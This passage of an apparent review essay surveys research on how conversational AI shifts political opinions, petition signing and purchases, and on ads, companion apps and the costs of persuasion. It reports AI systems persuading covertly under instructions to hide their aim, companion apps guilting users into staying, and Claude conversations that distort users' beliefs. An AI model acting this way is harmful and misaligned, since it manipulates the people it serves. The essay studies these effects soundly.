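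Chen and colleagues found evidence against the simplest version of this account. They told models to use facts, the instruction that had worked best in the *Science* experiments, and it made no difference overall. Models with the instruction moved people by 19.6 points on college fees, compared with 21.0 for models told only to be persuasive. The instruction seemed to help Claude slightly, but it cut GPT-4.1's average effect on the two issues from 17.1 points to 12.7. In a second experiment in November 2025, GPT-5's effect was 11.0 points with the instruction and 20.4 without it.

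The researchers also had an AI system rate 4,790 of the conversations. Opinions did not change more when the model cited more sources and numbers. They changed most in conversations where the model urged people to act, for example by calling a politician. This does not prove that the urging changed their minds, because a model may urge people to act mostly when they already seem convinced.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the two teams got different results partly because they tested different models. The choice of issues may also matter, because Chen and colleagues used only two, and many Americans had probably already heard the main arguments about one of them, the minimum wage. In the British experiments with debaters, AI's lead was larger among people who knew less about the issue, at 7.0 points compared with 5.4. New facts may therefore persuade people mainly on subjects they have not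 thought much about. The evidence that AI is more persuasive when it writes more and faster is stronger than the evidence that it is more persuasive when told to use facts.

### How quickly the effects fade

One month after the first *Science* experiment, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained, whereas the effect of the Texas governor's television advertisements disappeared within about a week.

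In September 2026 Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues went back to the people who had talked with AI, debaters, canvassers or online workers. They got answers from 2,782 of them, five to ten months after the conversations. The table gives the effects on opinions in points, with 95 per cent intervals for the later effects.

| Persuader | Straight after the conversation | Five to ten months later |
|---|---|---|
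| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) |
| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) |

At the follow-up, about one seventh of AI's persuasive effect remained, and the human effect was no longer detectable. AI's lead over humans had shrunk to 1.5 points but was still statistically significant. The researchers had not registered the follow-up in advance, but they found that people who had talked with humans were about as likely to answer it as those who had talked with AI.

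The two follow-ups suggest that the effect on people's opinions fades quickly at first and then more slowly. If people had kept only about 40 per cent of it from each month to the next, less than a thousandth would have remained after ten months. The comparison is rough because the two sets of experiments used different models and issues.

The effect on donations did not last either. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, participants received another £1 and could again donate some of it. Neither those who had talked with AI nor those who had talked with a canvasser gave detectably more than the control group. This matters more for a charity that hopes for regular giving than for one that needs a single donation.

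### From opinions to actions

Campaigns usually want people to act, but someone who agrees with a cause may never do so. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured whether people signed real petitions. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, models used conversations of about seven minutes to seek signatures for causes such as electoral reform and better treatment of pigs. To sign, people had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the organisation behind the petition.

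Talking with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a conversation on an unrelated subject. In the first experiment, people also gave the organisation about 8 pence more from a bonus of 50 pence to £4.

Methods that changed opinions more did not reliably win more signatures. Across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Across the eight strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18. AI increased both support and signing, so these correlations describe only differences between methods. They are imprecise because there were so few methods to compare. The 95 per cent intervals run from about −0.5 to 0.5 in the first experiment and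 from −0.6 to 0.8 in the second, so a moderate relationship remains possible.

In the second experiment, instructing the model to give facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for winning signatures, raising signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and letting the model choose freely among all the strategies raised it most, by 23.7 points. Even the worst strategy had a substantial effect, so getting someone into a conversation mattered more than the choice of technique.

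Signing rose mainly among people who already supported the cause, while opinions changed mainly among those who did not. Election campaigns show the same distinction between mobilisation and persuasion. A trial that measures only opinions may therefore miss AI's effect on supporters who have not yet acted. The extra signatures are also weak evidence that AI can make people act against their views.

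### Paid participants and easy actions

Nearly all the participants in these trials were paid online volunteers, who received about £12 an hour in the British trials. People who agree to discuss politics with a stranger or a chatbot for money may respond differently from those who would refuse. Payment also gave participants a reason to keep reading, although in the *Science* experiments they could leave after two rounds and still be paid. They stayed for seven on average, which suggests that many found the conversation interesting once it had started. This does not show that they would have started it without payment, and reaching unpaid people is a separate difficulty.

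Participants may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find and adjusted their answers. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues argue that an effect that lasts for months is hard to explain this way. Their argument is sound, but it applies only to the part of the effect that lasted. The 1.9 points left at the follow-up are probably a real change of opinion, while some of the other 11 points could have been politeness or a passing impression. The petitions are better evidence here, because people had to give their names to a real organisation.

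Even so, signing a petition takes a minute and costs nothing, and participants donated from money they had just been given. None of these trials recorded how people voted, and none involved giving up a large sum or changing a habit. Their results may not apply to decisions that people take more seriously.

### How close this comes to reliable control

Conversational AI does best on direction, one of the four conditions for reliable control (the others are size, durability and predictability). The models in these trials almost always argued for the side the researchers had assigned, and they moved people both ways on the same issue. In Chen and colleagues' second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted 26 per cent of a policy's opponents towards support and 12 per cent of its supporters away from it, after subtracting the changes in the control groups.

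The immediate effects are large for political persuasion but well short of determining what people do. In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, 48 per cent of people who initially opposed a position supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking with the various groups of humans. In the more successful petition experiment, the conversations changed the decision of about one person in five, assuming they put nobody off signing. A shift of about 2 points after most of a year suggests little lasting control over people, though it could still matter across a large population.

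Liu and colleagues ran a quiz in which a partner, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried to talk each player into the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. They paid players for correct answers and human partners for successful persuasion. Overall, players followed Claude 67.5 per cent of the time and human partners 59.9 per cent. When the partner argued for a wrong answer, players followed Claude 45.7 per cent of the time and human partners 35.4 per cent.

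Players varied widely around those averages, with some following Claude on one question in ten and others on all ten. Because each player answered only ten questions, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points between players, but Liu and colleagues observed 20. Some people were therefore more easily led than others, but a persuader would have had trouble identifying them from a single short quiz.

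Someone trying to change a person's mind might talk to them repeatedly, to make up for effects that fade and attempts that fail. In the quiz, Claude became less persuasive as the questions went on, while human partners did not. Liu and colleagues attribute this to players discovering that Claude was unreliable. People seldom find out so quickly whether a political claim is true, so they may not be protected in the same way outside a quiz. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would keep an opinion changed or change it further.

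## Assistants that people consult by choice

People start the exchange with an AI assistant themselves, whereas an advertisement interrupts them and they usually know that someone paid for it. A woman who asks an assistant which pension to choose wants an answer, may act on it the same day, and may not see it as an attempt to influence her. She will probably ask the assistant another question the next day.

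These differences could make an assistant more influential than an advertisement. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites evidence that people resist unwelcome views less when they come from chatbots, because they see chatbots as less biased than human sources and less intent on persuading them. People also tend to ask for advice when they are unsure, and advertisements and campaigns have most affected people who knew little about the product or candidate. But most assistants are not instructed to argue for anything, so trials in which researchers told a model to persuade cannot show how much ordinary use influences people.

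### What people ask about politics

For *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues surveyed 2,499 British adults just after the July 2024 general election. About a third of chatbot users, or up to 13 per cent of eligible voters, had used a chatbot to look up political information relevant to their vote. LSE's *How AI is shaping elections* (2026) describes a later survey of more than 2,000 British adults that found this use was growing. According to XYZ's *When chatbots become political advisers*, one in five Britons now uses AI to find out about politics.

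Perhaps few people who consult assistants about politics ask how to vote. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an analysis of real conversations, finds that a substantial share of political use is practical work with documents and official bodies. People ask for help with drafting, translating or summarising, and some would otherwise have had no help.

### Influence without an instruction to persuade

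Many studies find that language models lean slightly to the left. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, tested whether models pass their leanings on. They first compared the answers of 43 models with the votes of American legislators and judges and the views of ordinary voters. The models looked moderate overall only because strongly liberal positions on some issues offset strongly conservative ones on others.

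The researchers then randomly assigned voters to discuss an issue with a model. On average, people moved 3.5 percentage points towards the model's own position. This average combines models told to argue for a side with models given no such instruction. The instructed models moved people over 10 points more than the uninstructed ones, which had no detectable effect. The estimate for the uninstructed models was precise enough to rule out even the smallest effect that the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

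A model's political leaning is weak evidence that it influences its users. University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports an audit that asked chatbots to take positions on statements from Danish election quizzes, and concludes that people should not use them for political advice. Such an audit measures what a chatbot would tell someone who asked outright for its opinion, not what it would say to someone discussing a policy with it.

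*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) found that ordinary discussion changes people's views. In the study, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six models, some about policy and others about travel. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44 per cent of people said afterwards that the conversation had changed their views. On questions about American politics, the typical answer moved by 0.94 points on a scale from 0 to 10. This figure counts movements in either direction, so it is not comparable with the average effects reported in persuasion trials, where opposite movements cancel out.

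The researchers compared the changes in opinion with those in deliberative polls, in which randomly chosen citizens read balanced material, question experts and discuss the subject in small groups. Opinions on each question tended to move in the same direction in both cases, which the researchers take as a sign that the models' influence was mostly healthy. However, deliberation brought people's views closer together, while talking to a model did not. The similar direction also doesn't show that people changed their minds for equally good reasons.

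These results are compatible with those of Aldahoul and colleagues, who looked only for movement towards the model's own position. A conversation can change many people's answers without moving the group as a whole towards that position, if people draw different conclusions from it.

Even accurate answers can shift opinions, because a summary has to leave things out. In an experiment described in Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026), people read popular chatbots' summaries in response to simple questions about historical events. The summaries changed readers' social and political opinions, though nobody had asked the chatbots to persuade. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) describes the shifts as subtle and notes that they occurred even when the information was correct.

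### Chatbots compared with search engines

People who don't ask a chatbot will often use a search engine instead, so the effect of using a chatbot depends on what they would have learned from searching. Luettgau and colleagues randomly assigned 1,147 people to research political subjects, such as immigration and climate change, with either a chatbot or a search engine. Belief in true claims rose, and belief in false claims fell, by nearly the same amount in both groups. The chatbot group finished 6 to 10 per cent sooner.

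Research widened the gap between belief in true and false claims by 0.26 in the units of the study's statistical model. Using a chatbot instead of a search engine changed that gain by 0.02, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.09 to 0.13. The researchers had decided beforehand to treat differences of that size as negligible. But the interval is wide compared with the gain, so chatbots could have been anywhere from a third less effective than search to 50 per cent more effective.

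People's political views also became more progressive after they researched a subject, to the same extent whether they used a chatbot or a search engine. Without the search engine group, this would have looked like the effect of a left-leaning model.

In a further trial with 1,711 people, the researchers told GPT-4o either to argue for a randomly chosen view or to agree with the user, and neither instruction changed what people came to believe. This is surprising, given how effectively models persuade people in other trials when instructed to. Perhaps people were harder to persuade here because their task was to find out whether claims were true. The researchers note that they tested only short sessions on four issues, and did not test any models known for extreme bias.

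*Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News* compared GPT-4o with Google News as a source of news, and found that GPT-4o retrieved less relevant and more controversial material. People who used GPT-4o thought they had learned more, but were worse at recognising misinformation. This casts some doubt on studies that rely on users' own reports, such as *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), in which users of a voting-advice chatbot mostly agreed that they understood the political landscape better.

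### Writing assistants with an opinion

An assistant that suggests the next words of an email or essay can influence people without answering any question. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some received suggestions from a model based on GPT-3, which the researchers had set up to favour one side. The suggestions affected the opinions people expressed in their posts and in a survey afterwards.

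In *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (2026), Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested the same idea in two experiments with 2,582 people in total. People's attitudes again moved towards the position of the assistant's suggestions, and most did not notice that the suggestions were biased. People who only read similar suggestions as plain text changed their attitudes less, so the influence came partly from writing with the assistant. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect.

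The researchers built these assistants to be one-sided, so the experiments do not measure the influence of an ordinary email program. In both experiments, participants also answered the surveys immediately after the writing task. The results on warnings matter most for policy, because a rule requiring companies to disclose bias would depend on people being able to correct for it.

### The search-ranking experiments

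Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson raised similar worries about search engines a decade earlier. Their 2015 paper, *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)*, reported five randomised experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Participants used a mock search engine to read about election candidates. Everyone could reach the same pages, but some people saw the pages favouring one candidate first. Epstein and Robertson concluded that biased rankings could shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20 per cent or more, usually without their noticing.

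Epstein has also said that the shift can reach 80 per cent in some demographic groups. Zweig, in *Watching the watchers*, examined both figures, which newspapers had widely repeated. Both figures express the change as a percentage of a candidate's initial support. If 50 of 100 undecided voters prefer a candidate before searching and 60 do afterwards, the shift counts as 20 per cent, although the candidate gained only 10 of the 100 voters. The 80 per cent figure is also the highest among many groups, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high by chance.

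The American experiments were more likely to find large effects because people chose between candidates in an Australian election, about whom they knew almost nothing, and the mock search engine was their only source. The experiment in India used a real election in progress. Epstein and Li's later study of subjects other than elections, *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, left out people with strong opinions, which also made large effects more likely. The experiments are good evidence that rankings can influence people who have no view yet, but they do not show that Google has used its rankings this way, an accusation that Epstein (2023) took to the US Senate in *America's Digital Shield*.

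The basic effect seems to be real. Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2018), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, repeated the experiment as part of a study with 3,600 people in 39 countries and found a shift of 39 per cent. Telling people that the ranking was biased cut this to 22 per cent, and a more detailed warning cut it to 14. Warnings worked better here than with the writing assistants. One likely reason is that people can respond to a biased ranking by looking further down the page, and those who saw the warnings spent more time on lower-ranked results. A chatbot normally gives a single answer, without other results to compare it with.

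### Shopping with a chatbot

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested what happens when an assistant has a commercial motive its user doesn't know about. The researchers asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue, in which a random fifth of the books had been secretly marked as sponsored. Some people used an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top, and others talked with one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

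Afterwards, people said whether they had noticed any bias and which books they thought the system had promoted. In the last column of the table, people who noticed no bias score zero, and everyone else scores the share of the books they named that were sponsored.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Identified the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
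| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Moving from a search page to a chatbot did not by itself significantly change how many people chose a sponsored book, but instructing the chatbot to persuade had a very large effect. Compared with the search page, the persuasion rate was 50 per cent (0.388 / 0.776), meaning that half of the people who would otherwise have picked another book took a sponsored one. The chatbot was less persuasive when its intent was hidden, but it still influenced many people, and fewer than one in six noticed any bias.

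The warning and labels lowered the share of people who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The published standard errors imply a confidence interval from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1, so labels may help somewhat. Most people who had the warning still chose a sponsored book.

These effects are far larger than those of ordinary advertisements, probably in part because the stakes were low. When the researchers offered people a dollar in place of the book they had chosen, about two thirds of each group took the dollar. Another 5 per cent or so of those who had used a persuasive chatbot did so after learning about the sponsorship. Salvi and colleagues take the initial similarity between groups as evidence that the chatbot had convinced people, because they valued their books as much as those who had chosen without persuasion.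 But it also means that most participants cared little about which book they got, and the effects of defaults show how easily indifferent people can be steered. A chatbot might have much less influence over someone choosing a car.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

In October 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling". In February 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, on its free service and its cheapest subscription in the United States. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads In ChatGPT For Free And Go Users* reports that a labelled advertisement appears below the answer. OpenAI chooses it based on the subject of the conversation and the user's past chats and responses to advertisements. Users can turn off personalisation, advertisers see only overall figures, and conversations about health or politics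 carry no advertisements.

ChatGPT's advertising business has grown quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put advertising revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August, or about a dollar a year for each weekly user. In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported more than 100,000 advertisers so far, 89 countries and 1.2 billion weekly users. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* puts the number of advertisers in late August at 20,000.

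OpenAI argues that advertising pays for a free service that many people could not otherwise afford, and helps them discover products they need. The company also promises that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers. If it keeps that promise, the 61 per cent figure from the book experiment does not apply, because the model in that experiment promoted the books. The group that saw sponsored books first, with neutral descriptions, is a closer match, although those books were not labelled as sponsored and appeared among the recommendations rather than below them.

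Outsiders would find it hard to check the promise, since an answer could be biased in which products it mentions and how warmly it describes them. The line between answer and advertisement may also become less clear. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI will soon test ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI plans to let users ask an advertisement questions before they buy. Such a conversation would be openly commercial, like the labelled version in the book experiment, in which most people still chose a sponsored book.

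Early advertisers were quoted about $60 per 1,000 views, or 6 cents per view. If each extra sale earns $30 in profit, an advertisement at that price breaks even with one extra sale per 500 views. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) announced more tools for measuring results, including partnerships with attribution firms, which credit sales to advertisements that buyers saw earlier. Without randomised control groups, advertisers using these tools could repeat the mistakes that eBay made with search advertising.

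### Companionship and dependence

Some people use an assistant mainly for company. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by a team from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. In the trial, 981 people used ChatGPT every day for four weeks, by text or with one of two kinds of voice, and were assigned personal, impersonal or open-ended topics. People who used it more were lonelier, depended on it more emotionally and socialised less.

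The trial cannot show that ChatGPT makes people lonely, although press reports often interpreted it that way. The researchers randomised the voice and the topic but not the time people spent, so any link between time spent and loneliness may arise because lonely people talk to a chatbot more. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial also cannot estimate ChatGPT's effect on the average user.

Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School have found both benefits and harms in companion apps, which offer a simulated friend or partner. In one set of experiments, talking to an AI companion temporarily relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), they examined 1,200 goodbyes from users of six popular apps. In roughly four cases in ten, the companion's reply discouraged the user from leaving, for example by making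 them feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss.

Researchers tested replies that companion apps use to keep people from leaving on 3,300 American adults. The most effective kind increased activity in the app after a goodbye by up to 14 times, though from a low base, because most people leave at once after saying goodbye. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or annoyance, and the more coercive replies made them more inclined to give up the app. The tactic can therefore lengthen one session but reduce later use. One of the six apps never used it, so companion apps can work without it.

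### Distorted beliefs and surrendered judgement

Companies that run assistants can look for harm in real conversations. For *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Anthropic and the University of Toronto used a model to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude. About one in 1,300 carried a severe risk that Claude was distorting the user's picture of reality, for instance by confirming a delusion. In about one in 2,100, Claude risked replacing the user's moral judgement, as when someone asked it to decide whether a partner was abusive. In about one in 6,000, it risked taking over the user's actions, for example by writing personal messages that the user sent unchanged. Milder cases were much more common. Users rated the risky conversations more favourably than average, so training on user approval could make them more frequent.

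In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and 0.15 per cent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. If the same rates held among 1.2 billion weekly users, the first group would include about 840,000 people and the second about 1.8 million.

These figures do not measure how much harm assistants caused. Some people with psychosis who use chatbots would have had the same delusions without them. The classifiers processed only the text, so they could not detect whether users believed the answers or acted on them, and both companies were assessing their own products. The figures also leave out the good that assistants do in similar conversations, such as talking people out of conspiracy theories or persuading someone in distress to call a doctor.

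A rate per conversation is also a poor guide to the risk to each person. Someone who has five conversations a day has about 1,800 in a year. If severe distortions of reality occurred at random, about three quarters of such users would experience at least one within the year. In practice they probably cluster among a small number of vulnerable people, who may experience them repeatedly while most users never do. To find out, the companies would have to follow the same users for months and report how their beliefs and relationships changed.

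## Does the record of small effects carry over to AI?

Many people who doubt that AI will sway elections reason from older media. Felix Simon, who studies AI and news at Oxford, argues this way. Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, calls fears about AI a revival of the myth that microtargeting could swing votes. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) also expects the fears to outstrip reality, because most people will go on reading little political news and public opinion will stay hard to change for long. Their reasoning can be set out in four steps:

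1. Attempts at mass persuasion have mostly had small effects.
2. The effects were small because attention is scarce, people's opinions are often settled, rivals send opposing messages, and effects fade.
3. AI leaves these causes in place.
4. AI's influence across a population will therefore be small too.

The conclusion is about averages. Even if it is right, a chatbot could still do serious harm to a few vulnerable people.

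### Exceptions to the record

Critics can dispute that the recorded effects are consistently small. Fox News moved votes, campaigns on ballot measures had an average effect of about 3 points, and X's ranking algorithm shifted opinions when researchers switched it on. Experiments that switch an influence off may also miss changes it has already made.

Most of these exceptions fit the proposed causes, however. Ballot measures carry no party label, so fewer voters have settled opinions about them. Fox News and X did not have to buy attention, because their audiences came back by choice. The exceptions therefore support the explanation for small effects, but they weaken the prediction that AI's effects will also be small. An assistant that someone consults every day is more like a television channel than a leaflet, because the user chooses to return to it.

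Another possible cause of advertisements' small effects is that they cannot answer a viewer's objections, whereas a chatbot can. But canvassers can answer objections too, and personal contact in general elections changed candidate choice by only about 0.6 points on average, an estimate that could easily be due to chance. In the British text conversations, AI was nearly twice as persuasive as professional canvassers. If that ratio held in a general election, AI's effect would be about 1.1 points, which is still small, though this calculation is crude.

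*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) gives another reason to expect little change: advertisers, campaigns and governments have already spent a long time refining their techniques. The results with elite debaters count against this, since AI beat people who had trained for years. It won largely by writing more and faster than a human could, however refined their technique.

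### The price of attention

A message's total effect is the number of people it reaches multiplied by its average effect on each. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that reach varies far more than average effect. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but the most persuasive messages are rarely even ten times as persuasive as average ones. An ordinary message that reaches a million people will therefore usually have a larger total effect than a very persuasive one that reaches 10,000.

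Most trials of AI persuasion measure only the effect on people who have agreed to a conversation. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, also estimated what it costs to get people into one. The older models they used, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, persuaded people about as well as campaign videos did. About a month after either a video or a conversation, support for lower college fees for illegal immigrants was still about 5 percentage points higher than in the control group.

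They then tried three ways of recruiting people to talk with a chatbot. Two used advertisements on Meta's platforms, and one of these advertisements offered a dollar for taking part. The third used Prolific, a website where people answer surveys for money. They calculated the cost per person persuaded by dividing the cost of a conversation by 0.05, assuming that the whole 5-point effect would carry over from the experiment.

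| Method | Cost per conversation or view | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, unpaid, through Meta advertisements | $3.68 | $74 |
| Chatbot, $1 payment, through Meta advertisements | $2.64 | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |
| Video advertisement on YouTube | $0.05 | $100 |

Running the model cost about 5 cents per conversation, so nearly all the money went on getting people to take part. Cheaper models would therefore hardly change the total, but more persuasive ones would lower the cost per person persuaded in proportion to their added effect. Chen and colleagues later found that, on the same issue, newer models had about 1.5 times the effect of a campaign video. If that advantage lasted, the cost per person persuaded would fall to between $32 and $49.

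The comparison with video is much less certain than it looks in the table. Chen, Kalla and colleagues assumed that a video seen in real life has only 1 per cent of its effect in a survey, where people have to watch and pay attention. That was the lowest estimate from the 12 academics and campaign professionals they asked. The median was 14 per cent, which would cut the cost of persuading someone by video from $100 to about $7. If the chatbot's effect also shrank to 14 per cent, the cost of persuading someone by chatbot would rise to between $340 and $530.

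The low figure is defensible for videos, because presidential advertisements had roughly 100 to 200 times as large an effect in surveys as in election results. This suggests that 1 per cent or less of the effect measured in a survey carries over to elections. It is harder to defend the assumption that a chatbot's effect carries over in full. The chatbot should lose less of its effect than the video, because someone who answers an advertisement and types replies has at least paid attention, but the people recruited through Meta seemed less engaged than those on Prolific. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, adds that participants knew they were in a scientific study and may have seen the chatbot as more neutral than one run by a campaign.

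Also, all these prices are for changing an opinion on a policy, though Chen, Kalla and colleagues sometimes call them the cost of a vote.

Scale is a further obstacle. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a chatbot that talked to all of them would persuade about 5,500. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering a dollar, 73 (0.9 per cent) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and persuade 57,000 people. A month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million viewers and would persuade 21,000 on the 1 per cent assumption, or 294,000 on the experts' median.

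Campaigns may find cheaper ways to reach voters. They already send billions of text messages in each election cycle, and volunteers use texting platforms to hold two-way conversations with voters. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite reports that campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI for such conversations. Using AI would remove the need for volunteers, though people could still ignore the messages. As the case of Cambridge Analytica showed, the use of a method is not evidence that it works, and firms that sell AI outreach have the same reason to exaggerate as Cambridge Analytica did.

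A different objection is that people already give AI their attention. *Risks from AI persuasion* argues that persuasion has been limited so far because it takes a lot of personal interaction, and that friends and partners probably influence people's views far more than strangers do. AI could greatly affect the opinions of people who spend many hours with it, even if it isn't an exceptional persuader.

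The hours people already spend with AI assistants are a good reason to doubt that attention will always be scarce for AI, but a campaign cannot simply use those hours. Someone who asks an assistant to plan a holiday will not hear the case for a tax cut unless the company that runs the assistant allows it. The few companies whose assistants people already use can therefore get attention easily, while nearly everyone else who wants to persuade the public will still struggle to get it.

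### Dislike of AI outreach

People might also refuse to talk with a campaign's chatbot because they object to the practice. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to name a political issue that mattered to them. Each person then read about a campaign on the other side of that issue that wanted to talk. The campaign used either a person or a chatbot, and its aim was either to inform or to persuade.

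The table gives the difference that using a chatbot made, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Response | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | +0.02 | −0.03 |
| Acceptability of the outreach | −0.58 | −0.55 |
| Intention to avoid future campaign contact | +0.38 | +0.50 |
| Negative view of the organisation | +0.55 | +0.48 |

All the differences are statistically significant except those in willingness to take part. People disliked the chatbot and thought less of the campaign for using it, but were no less willing to talk to it. In Britain, people who usually avoid political conversations were relatively more open to a chatbot than to a person, so AI might reach some people canvassers cannot.

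Participants only imagined the encounter, and stated willingness is a poor guide to behaviour. Average willingness was just below the middle of the scale in both countries, but fewer than one in a hundred people who saw the Meta advertisement had a real conversation. Damage to the organisation's reputation may matter more to a campaign. If a chatbot persuades 1 per cent of the people who hear about it and annoys 20 per cent, it may lose more support than it gains.

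### Labels and stated purposes

Once people are talking to an AI, telling them so makes little difference to how much it persuades them. Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave people policy messages that shifted their views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Some people saw a label saying that the message was written by an AI or by a human, and nearly 95 per cent of them believed it. The labels had no significant effect on how far people's views moved or on how accurate they thought the message was. Chen, Kalla and colleagues also found no difference between a chatbot presented as an AI and one presented as a person.

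Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested this kind of notice in the week before the rule took effect. A chatbot running on GPT-5.6 Terra argued for a policy in conversations with 1,500 British adults. It moved people 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without any notice and 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. In every group, 98 to 99 per cent of people knew they were talking to a chatbot, so the label added almost no new information.

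A third group saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to hide its aim. This group moved only 6.3 points. They argued back more, rated the conversation as more manipulative and supported stronger penalties for the campaign. The estimated effect of the notice was negative for all 60 policies in the experiment.

Earlier warnings about biased writing assistants had no effect, and labels on sponsored books had little if any. The notice may have worked better because it revealed a specific plan and the intention to conceal it. Participants had to exchange at least two rounds of messages, whereas real voters could leave at once, so the notice might reduce persuasion further in practice. But people could also get used to such notices and stop reading them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that a notice can be trusted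 only as far as the organisation that writes it, and they argue that the law should make such statements binding and open to audit.

Scepticism can therefore weaken AI persuasion considerably, but only if people know the purpose of the conversation, not just that they are talking to a machine.

### Settled opinions

Conversational AI seems to be less persuasive in the same contests where advertisements are. In the *Nature* experiments, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points, but Bailey and Torres report an effect of about 10 points in the Canadian and Polish elections. In the British trials on policies, the immediate effect was 12.9 points. These studies differ in many ways, but they show the familiar pattern of small effects in American presidential races and larger ones where fewer people have firm views.

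In the British trials, AI did win over nearly half of the people who had opposed its position. But the debaters chose those issues because they expected to argue them persuasively, and a person can oppose a policy without having thought much about it.

Outside an experiment, people can also avoid arguments they dislike. Simon expects them to discount what AI tells them when it clashes with their views, as they already do with politicians and newspapers they distrust. An assistant that kept arguing with its users might lose them to one that agreed with them. Switching would protect their settled opinions from change, but it would also reinforce them.

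### What a lasting effect adds up to

AI's effects fade, though more slowly than those of most advertisements. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that about a third of the shift in the *Nature* experiments remained weeks later. A third would be 1.3 points for the likely Trump voters. In the British trials, 1.9 points remained after five to ten months.

If 1 per cent of people talk with an AI that argues for one side, and each keeps a shift of 1.9 points, the population average moves by 0.019 points. If 30 per cent do, it moves by 0.57 points. The confidence interval for the lasting effect runs from 0.4 to 3.3 points, so the 0.57 could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.0.

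Repeated conversations could change the estimate more than any other factor in it. The next table compares the effect of one conversation with two guesses about the effect of ten. In one guess, each conversation adds half as much lasting change as the one before, and in the other, each adds the full 1.9 points. The figures are average shifts across the whole population on a 100-point scale.

| Share of people who talk with the AI | One conversation | Ten, each adding half as much as the last | Ten, each adding 1.9 points |
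|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.019 | 0.038 | 0.19 |
| 13% | 0.25 | 0.49 | 2.5 |
| 30% | 0.57 | 1.1 | 5.7 |

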